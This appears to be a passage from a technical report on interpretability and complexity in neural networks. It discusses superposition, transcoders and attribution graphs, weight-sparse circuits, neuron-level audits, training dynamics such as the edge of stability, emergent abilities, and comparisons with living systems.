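To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the products. If only cats are present, the result is 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative numbers with zero removes the error. If cats and cars are both present, each scores only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

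This layer performs a very simple computation, equivalent to three independent detectors. But someone who recorded neuron 1 would see it react to cats, cars and Paris, and might conclude that the network was disorganized. Larger layers have room for much more overlap, since a thousand neurons allow only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

### Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

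If superposition is the problem, researchers can try to undo it by using a sparse dictionary to find the directions. A sparse dictionary is a second, wider network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the layer above, it should find one feature for each concept.

The most common kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, describes activity at one point in a network but not the calculation that produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each of its features typically combines a great many neurons, so circuits built from these features can become too large to study. They explored transcoders, which replace a whole layer of neurons with a wider layer in which few units are active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature contribute to all later layers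 as well. Training their transcoder minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

In the first sum, which runs over the layers, y is the true output of a layer of neurons and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it. In the second, aᵢ is the activity of feature i, wᵢ is the list of weights through which the feature acts on later layers, and c and λ are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features. Raising λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

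Ameisen and colleagues then build an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how the features produced one particular output:

1. They run the model on a prompt and replace its neurons with transcoder features.
2. They add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
3. They draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activity times the weight that connects the two.
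4. They remove the nodes that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent.
5. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.
6. They suppress or activate features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error nodes guarantee that the output matches the original model's, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts, excluding easy prompts on which the original was at least 80 per cent confident. Interventions in the original model give better evidence, because the transcoder might compute the same output in a different way.

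### Two-step recall and addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial language model, using 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

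In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Together, these two paths raised the score of "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and the model produced the names of other state capitals. The team then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found the features for California. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the model produced "Sacramento". The model therefore uses an intermediate step, although the graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside it.

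For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel routes. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining them gives 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not appear in the graph.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text without sums. It helped the model complete a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A description based on bare sums therefore correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a very different input.

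Other researchers have described arithmetic in language models differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the clock algorithm from the small addition networks, and Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics". These accounts may all be partly right, since Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they examined.

The published examples are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method freezes attention, it can track what information moves between tokens but not why. One important step in finding the opposite of "small" seemed to work through attention, so it was missing from the graph. They describe their most consistent finding as "the massive complexity underlying the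 model's responses even in relatively simple contexts".

Complexity here means that a faithful account of the model's computation would need an overwhelmingly large graph, not that the model organises itself as an ecosystem does. The output "Austin" was not hard to predict, although most of the computation behind it is still unexplained.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train models that are easier to interpret, instead of disentangling ordinary models after training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

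The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. At the end of the quoted text, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type.

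Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested lists. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model closes two lists if the average is high enough. This method is unreliable because the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but only 0.01 among 200. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to leave out a bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the model to close two lists when there was only one.

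The missing bracket follows from a mechanism that takes two sentences to describe. A programmer who didn't know the circuit would probably be baffled by the error, and might take it as a sign that the network was beyond understanding.

The researchers chose circuits that seemed simple to explain in detail, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as equally capable dense models, and the team has not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. This result is preliminary. Gao and colleagues also accept that more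 capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Researchers have since examined these networks one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of weights in dense models.

### The return to single neurons

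In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are interpretable. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

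Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles". About 90 per cent of these poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. In Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one pattern and expanded to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

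The two projects used different models, tools and criteria, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. A list of neurons' jobs also doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce a word.

Two follow-ups tested parts of the argument. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined whether a description of a neuron helped to detect the inputs that activate it, simulate its activity and compose new inputs for it. They concluded that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

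Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, because the software is called John the Ripper and John is the author of a Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John". In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

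If these findings hold up, dictionaries mostly solve a problem that modern language models do not have. Neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, and dictionary features a better one, if superposition is in fact common. In either case, at least some of the apparent clutter comes from describing the models badly.

### Does complexity make the search hopeless?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that searching for compact mechanisms in language models is a mistake, because the models are complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections. They say researchers should not expect to explain a model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule.

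Their main argument is that an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for people to work with, perhaps a paragraph. If it could, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller and more efficient model. A summary could leave out the rare cases, but those are often where the risks are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of interpretability research. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding neurons involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Their explanation of how the model did the task worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

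The compression argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of an entire model, but few researchers expect one. An encyclopaedia would also lose most of its content if summarised in a paragraph, yet each article is easy to read. An understandable network also doesn't have to be more efficient. Gao and colleagues' sparse models are easier to understand than dense ones but need at least 100 times as much computing. The objection about rare cases is harder to answer, because the bracket circuit revealed an unusual failure only for one simple task in a small model.

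Researchers who favour looking inside models can reply that partial descriptions of a network are already enough to predict and change its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often selects a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" before the line began in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning.

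Hendrycks and Hiscott accept descriptions of this kind. They recommend "representation engineering", which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. The Texas features are also patterns across many neurons, so the two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both rely on coarse-graining, and they disagree mainly about how fine a description can be before it stops being useful.

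Two leading interpretability teams have also moved away from complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction.

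This change partly fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice, but Lindsey justifies it by urgency, not by saying that networks are too complex to explain. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less, and investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved. A team could make the same decision whether a full explanation was impossible or just slow to produce.

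### Poor methods and complex networks

All these methods leave something unexplained, such as the error nodes in every attribution graph or the roughly three-quarters of prompts that gave Lindsey and colleagues little insight. This could be because the model has no short explanation or because the method is bad. Neuroscientists' techniques, for example, missed most of the workings of a microprocessor that engineers fully understood. The amount left unexplained is therefore not enough to determine which reason applies.

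Better evidence would be a shorter description that still predicts accurately on new inputs. Researchers could describe a range of behaviour, then add the length of the description to the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes on inputs they had not used to write it. The definition of epiplexity uses a similar sum. If a new method reduced the total, part of what the old method left unexplained must have come from the method itself. Shone and Dunlap's neuron is a small example, since "adds the word John" covers both prompts more briefly than a list of their unrelated topics. The case for real complexity would be stronger if many different methods could improve their predictions only by adding at least as many bits of description as they saved in corrections. It would never be conclusive, because somebody might still find a shorter description.

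A description can easily fit the examples that suggested it, so it needs to be tested on new inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. The pattern disappeared when they tried another set of sentences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic that networks contain explanations that people can extract, but they too require explanations to be falsifiable.

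By this standard the bracket circuit does well, since a few lines of description predicted mistakes nobody had yet observed. Attribution graphs do less well because each covers a single prompt, so the total description grows with every prompt unless the same parts recur. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts and used them to explain how a model adds small numbers. But these connections were often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts, because real interactions were mixed with interference between unrelated features.

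## Studies of training and scale

Interpretability researchers usually examine a network after training. But a network resembles a complex system more closely during training, when each step feeds back into the next. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) argues that this complexity makes training hard for people to understand.

### Learning opacity

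Stein and Raidl define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and what effects those changes have. For example, researchers have struggled to explain why some networks begin to generalise long after they have memorised their examples. Stein and Raidl treat the weights as the state of a dynamical system, the update rule as its law of motion and the training data as its environment. They argue that training shares three properties with complex systems in nature: sensitive dependence on the starting state, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment.

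They also stress that a meteorologist cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, whereas people who train a network can have every starting weight, every example and all the code. If small measurement errors grow quickly, the meteorologist may be unable to tell whether a forecast failed because of the model or the measurements. The training program is itself an exact description of the process, and the people running it can stop it, copy the network, change one number and continue.

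Stein and Raidl therefore attribute learning opacity to a lack of "pragmatic understanding" rather than a lack of access. Pragmatic understanding is the ability to foresee the general character of a training run without doing the full calculation, and to steer it. This definition makes one kind of unpredictability a form of opacity, but it doesn't establish whether complexity causes that unpredictability.

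Training is also a debatable case of self-organisation, which Stein and Raidl describe as structure that arises from interactions among parts rather than from central control. A single program computes every weight's update from one loss that engineers chose, but nobody specifies the resulting arrangement of weights. The argument therefore depends mostly on the three specific properties.

### Sensitivity to the starting weights

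Stein and Raidl's evidence for sensitive dependence concerns initialisation strategies, the rules software uses to draw the random starting weights. They report that *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) found differences of up to 12 percentage points in test error between strategies. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network learned with one strategy but not with another. The strategies differed only in the parameters of a probability distribution, which Stein and Raidl consider a small change, though they accept that others may disagree.

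But a new strategy changes all the starting weights at once, and simple arithmetic can predict its effect. Suppose each unit adds up n inputs, multiplied by random weights with mean 0 and variance v, and replaces a negative sum with zero. On average, each layer then multiplies the squared size of the signal by nv/2. With v = 2/n, the squared size stays the same. With v = 1/n, it halves at every layer and falls to about a billionth after 30 layers. The two values of v differ only by a factor of two, but anyone who knows the formula can foresee that the second will cause trouble in a deep network.

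Researchers testing for sensitive dependence have to compare networks with nearly identical starting weights. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41 per cent of the test images correctly and the other 31 per cent. By the end of training, both were right about 90 per cent of the time.

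Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment many times and found that one-bit changes caused roughly as much variation as redrawing all the starting weights. With fresh weights, final accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points, but any two networks disagreed on about 11 per cent of the test images. Researchers can therefore forecast the classifier's accuracy well, but they have to run the training to find out which images it will get wrong. The same one-bit change made almost no difference to a linear model, which has no middle layers.

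Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined when this sensitivity occurs. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, slightly changed the copy, and trained both with identical data in an identical order. They then measured the "barrier" between the two final networks, which is how far the loss rises on a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

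barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. A barrier close to zero means the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the original random weights to produce any barrier.

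This supports Stein and Raidl better than the evidence they cite, at least for early training. It is weaker evidence of chaos in the strict sense, because neither the barriers nor the distances between the weights showed the exponential growth that a positive Lyapunov exponent would suggest. The pattern also varied between tasks. For some language models, more preliminary training made later training less stable.

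Kwok and colleagues could do this experiment only because they had the complete access that Stein and Raidl describe. A researcher who uses the same starting weights, data order and deterministic software can reproduce a run exactly, however sensitive it is. Sensitive dependence prevents her from predicting the details of a run before she carries it out, but it need not prevent her from understanding what the final network does.

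### Feedback and an exact solution

Stein and Raidl's second property is feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient of the loss, the gradient depends on all the current weights, and the update changes the gradient. They suggest this loop may be one reason nobody has a manageable theory of how individual weights evolve in realistic networks.

The loop exists even in cases that have an exact solution. Take a single weight x with the quadratic loss L(x) = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so gradient descent with step size η gives

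xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηSxₜ = (1 − ηS)xₜ

and therefore

xₜ = (1 − ηS)ᵗ x₀

The weight and its gradient affect each other, but we can calculate the millionth step without computing the earlier ones. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a loss curvature of S = 5, the weight halves at every step. With S = 15, it halves and changes sign. With S = 21, it changes sign and grows in size by 10 per cent, so training diverges. The boundary between shrinking and growing is S = 2/η, which is 20 here.

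Adding more weights does not change this. Linear regression fitted by squared error has a quadratic loss, and each weight's update can depend on all the others, but a suitable change of coordinates splits the problem into separate copies of the one-weight case. Feedback alone therefore does not make training opaque or complex. The predator-prey model that Stein and Raidl give as an example of feedback produces regular cycles.

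Stein and Raidl do not claim that feedback alone is enough to cause the difficulty. In a real network, it acts together with nonlinearity, because the curvature changes as the weights move. The difficulty then comes from the combination, and that claim needs its own evidence. They add that the lack of a theory forces researchers to rely on experiments, which are often biased towards a desired result or use vague concepts. These are faults of research practice that better experiments could correct.

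### A coarse-grained theory of training

In the quadratic case, training fails when the curvature exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, the largest curvature, or "sharpness", often rises to this value and then hovers around it. The weights oscillate and the loss sometimes goes up, but training does not collapse. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, and Stein and Raidl list it among the puzzling phenomena of training.

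Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an earlier explanation of why training survives. Suppose the weights are oscillating and are currently a distance x from their average position w, along u, the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient is then approximately

∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term pushes the weights back and forth. The last term is the gradient of the sharpness, so each step also reduces the sharpness a little. The larger the oscillations, the faster the sharpness falls. Once it drops below 2/η, the oscillations die down, so in this case feedback makes training more orderly.

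When several directions oscillate at once, they interact and the detailed path is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore average over the oscillations. The middle term cancels out because x is positive as often as negative, but x² is never negative, so the last term remains. For a single oscillating direction, the averaged path follows

dw/dt = −η [ ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w) ]

where σ² is the average of x². They do not have to measure σ², because only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η:

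σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets denote a dot product. Cohen and colleagues call this path a central flow and derived a version for any number of oscillating directions. They compared it with the actual training of several kinds of network. For a small image-recognition transformer, the predicted weights stayed close to the real ones over the long run, and the formula also predicted the size of the oscillations. The usual approximation, which leaves out the sharpness term, drifted away from the real weights.

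This is coarse-graining over time. The theory ignores the oscillations but keeps every weight, and using it still requires following the equation through the whole run, so it explains training but doesn't offer a quick forecast. The derivation is informal, and the theory applies only when every step uses all the training data, whereas engineers train language models on small batches. The theory also doesn't explain why sharpness tends to rise.

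Even so, the theory weakens the claim that training is opaque in principle. Stein and Raidl cite this work as evidence that a useful theory is hard to find, but it also provides one for a phenomenon that had puzzled researchers. They recommend coarse-graining as a promising approach but suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. *The Opacity of Descent* (2026) goes further, calling optimisation "a regime of essential opacity" and including the edge of stability among its examples. Humphreys defines essential opacity as opacity that no human effort could remove, but Cohen and colleagues have removed some of the opacity at the edge of stability.

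### Sensitivity to the training data

The third property, sensitivity to the environment, covers both the content of the training data and its order. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It performed differently on new images depending on whether, and for how long, it was first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. But any method that learns from data must depend on the data. This dependence does not by itself make a method opaque, since even a simple average changes when somebody adds a number to the list.

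Stein and Raidl's most striking example comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). Koh and Liang trained an image classifier to distinguish dogs from fish. They then altered one of its 1,800 training images, too slightly for a person to see, and retrained the classifier. Its predictions flipped for 16 of 30 test pictures of a particular dog. Stein and Raidl infer that nobody could anticipate such an effect by looking at the training images.

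This is weak evidence of complexity. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of the network, which is equivalent to logistic regression, one of the simplest and best-understood methods in statistics. They computed the alteration over many rounds to do as much damage as possible. They also chose an image that contained both a dog and a fish, about which the model was already unusually unsure. People could not see the change to the training images, but in the features that the top layer received, it moved them about as far as the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class.

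Koh and Liang could calculate the alteration because they had a formula for how a change to one training example affects a given prediction. The formula can also make a model easier to understand. In another experiment, they removed most of the children from data on about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict who would return to hospital. The model misjudged many children. Inspecting its weights did not reveal why, but the formula showed that the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient.

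The flipped predictions therefore show that someone with the weights and the formula can engineer a result that an outsider looking at the pictures may not foresee, but they do not show that the learning process was complex.

### Sudden abilities

People also fail to foresee what larger models will be able to do. The average error in predicting text falls smoothly as models grow, but in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities appeared abruptly. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent.

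In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose every answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then correct with probability p⁴, so one can estimate p from the scores.

| Parameters | Whole answer correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
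| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The implied accuracy rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and by about 11 between the last two. It therefore improves more slowly over the range where the original score seems to jump.

This does not explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that about 8 per cent of the most abrupt tasks in a large test collection remained abrupt under smoother metrics. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found, with every metric they used, that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's general prediction error falls below a threshold. A user who needs a correct sum also gains little from a model that gets most of the digits right.

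#### Variation between training runs

Most scaling studies train a single model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing.

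As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, except for an abrupt change at the size where success first became possible. Training only one model at each size can hide this gradual rise. If the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, the first two models might fail and the last two succeed, which would suggest that the ability first appears at the third size. The two clusters also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the loss on the worst-predicted digit, so the metric did not cause them.

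They found similar clusters in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some versions scored close to zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The clusters therefore mainly separate models that had learned to answer in the required format from models that had not. Answering in that format is a much more basic ability than knowing the answers. The models' general prediction error did not cluster in this way.

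Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used copies of Pythia, a family of small language models, saved during training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to continue it. The ability appeared abruptly, at a time that depended on the seed. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

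The jump coincided with new attention patterns. In one model, some attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) learned to look at the previous token, and others learned to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump and recovered most of the improvement.

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also studied how models learn attention patterns in a simpler task with a known correct one. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on three particular input bits and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped, and each drop occurred when the network learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. The order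 and timing of these drops varied with the random seed. When the researchers directed the network's attention to the correct bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

Here a rule that can be stated in one sentence produced abrupt progress whose timing nobody could have predicted. A sudden improvement is therefore poor evidence that the ability behind it is complex or impossible to explain.

#### Forecasting in 2026

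Researchers can predict a model's general prediction error from its size and data much better than they can predict when it will acquire a particular ability. If results cluster as Zhao and colleagues found, a forecast should give both the probability that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will perform. Estimating these takes many runs at each size, which is too expensive for the largest models. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training smaller models directly on a task can bring out an ability that otherwise appears only at larger sizes. This may give researchers some warning of what larger models will be able to do.

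The attention patterns have so far been less useful for this purpose. Baherwani and colleagues found that the patterns appear together with the ability, not clearly before it. The largest model they examined had only 410 million parameters. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a sequence, and the results may not carry over to abilities that combine many skills.

### What counts as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues object that neither surprise nor a sudden jump amounts to emergence. They reserve the word for a reorganisation that permits a shorter description which still predicts, and the change need not be abrupt. They list five signs, of which at least some should be present:

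- new organisation as the number of parts grows;
- a rapid change of phase that leads to a new description;
- compressed internal representations that the system uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- the use of what a system learned on one task to solve others.

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complicated behaviour that nobody put there. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model absorbs structure from a complicated environment, and adaptation adjusts its parts one by one.

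The distinction affects what researchers can infer from a test score. A computer program may fail until a programmer writes its last line and then suddenly work, without any emergence. A language model might likewise acquire an ability piece by piece from its training text. Krakauer and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must look inside a knowledge-in system. They also doubt the comparison with melting ice, because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of weights with a vast body of interdependent text.

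*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) defends the opposite conclusion, that the abilities of language models are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and arise from the cooperation of simple units, none of which has them. On this view, disputes about metrics and thresholds are irrelevant, because an ability that developed smoothly could be just as emergent. Other researchers attribute many of the abilities to in-context learning, a model's use of examples in its prompt. Havlík replies that the abilities are no less emergent for this, because inputs are an integral part of how a network works.

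Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that emergence need not be sudden. However, abilities that belong only to a whole system are very common. No single transistor in a pocket calculator can add, and no single unit in the nine-number network from the start of this report can tell whether exactly one input is 1. Engineers understand both systems completely. If these abilities count as emergent, then calling an ability emergent does not imply that the system is complex or opaque.

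Havlík also makes the stronger claim that nobody can derive a network's abilities from the activity of its neurons without running it. One of his main examples is delayed generalisation after memorisation. But Nanda and colleagues explained how a network that generalised in this way performs addition, including what most of its middle-layer neurons do. Havlík also cites Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment as a sign of complex dynamics, although final accuracy, the large-scale property in that experiment, hardly changed.

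Krakauer and colleagues' criteria are more useful because they can rule cases out. The addition network is a good candidate for knowledge-in emergence, since describing its mechanism as a few rotations on a circle is enough to predict what it does. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board internally is more mixed. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs suggest that a faithful description of a large language model as a whole would still be enormous, though a better method might shorten it.

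The criteria are inconsistent about a system's origin. Krakauer and colleagues write that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. That could exclude the addition network because it was trained, even though it has the kind of short internal description they ask for. Yet their own list of knowledge-in examples includes the response patterns of cells in the visual system, which evolution or learning produced. Judging a system by its present organisation, regardless of its origin, would avoid this inconsistency.

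The two accounts can even lead to opposite conclusions. If Rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can derive its later rows without running it, which fits Havlík's stronger claim. But Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining of it, so by Krakauer and colleagues' standard there is no evidence that it is emergent.

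## Comparison with brains and other living systems

Krakauer and colleagues put brains and language models in the same class because both absorb structure from a complicated environment. Some philosophers go further and argue that neural networks are opaque because they resemble brains. They are right only if trained networks share the features that make living systems complex, and if those features are what make living systems hard to understand.

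### Modules and degeneracy

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable. Their parts interact much more strongly within modules than between them, just as molecules interact more strongly within a cell than between cells. Simon illustrated this with a well-insulated building whose rooms have thick walls but contain cubicles with thin partitions.

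Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at a rate k, and between facing cubicles in different rooms at a much lower rate ε. If A and B are the average temperatures of the two rooms, then

dA/dt = ε(B − A)

The equation no longer contains the temperatures of the individual cubicles. With k = 1 and ε = 0.01 per minute, a temperature difference within a room halves in about 20 seconds, while a difference between the rooms takes about 35 minutes. After a few minutes, two numbers describe the building almost as well as four. Near-decomposability therefore makes a system easier to understand by making coarse-graining possible. Simon suspected that complex systems without this structure would largely escape our understanding.

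In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for such modules in trained networks. Trained networks usually split more cleanly into groups of tightly connected neurons than networks with random weights did. This is evidence of some modularity, but the modules may still interact a great deal.

Living systems also show degeneracy, meaning that different structures can do the same job. It differs from redundancy, where the spare parts are copies. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. About 450,000 produced a realistic rhythm, although their connection strengths varied widely.

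Trained networks are degenerate in this sense. Some networks trained to add use the "clock" algorithm and others use the "pizza" algorithm, and image classifiers with very different weights reach the same accuracy. Degeneracy can mislead researchers who remove one part at a time, because another part may take over. But it also means many details of a circuit don't affect its function, so a short description of the function may cover many different circuits.

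### Context and changing possibilities

A basic network model of the brain starts with a list of regions and the connections between them. Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, argues that no fixed list is adequate, because the relevant parts depend on the context. A region may act as one unit in one situation and as two in another, when dopamine affects some of its cells and serotonin affects others. Listing every subpopulation in advance is hardly practical, since the brain has more than 3,000 types of neuron and nobody knows which distinctions will matter.

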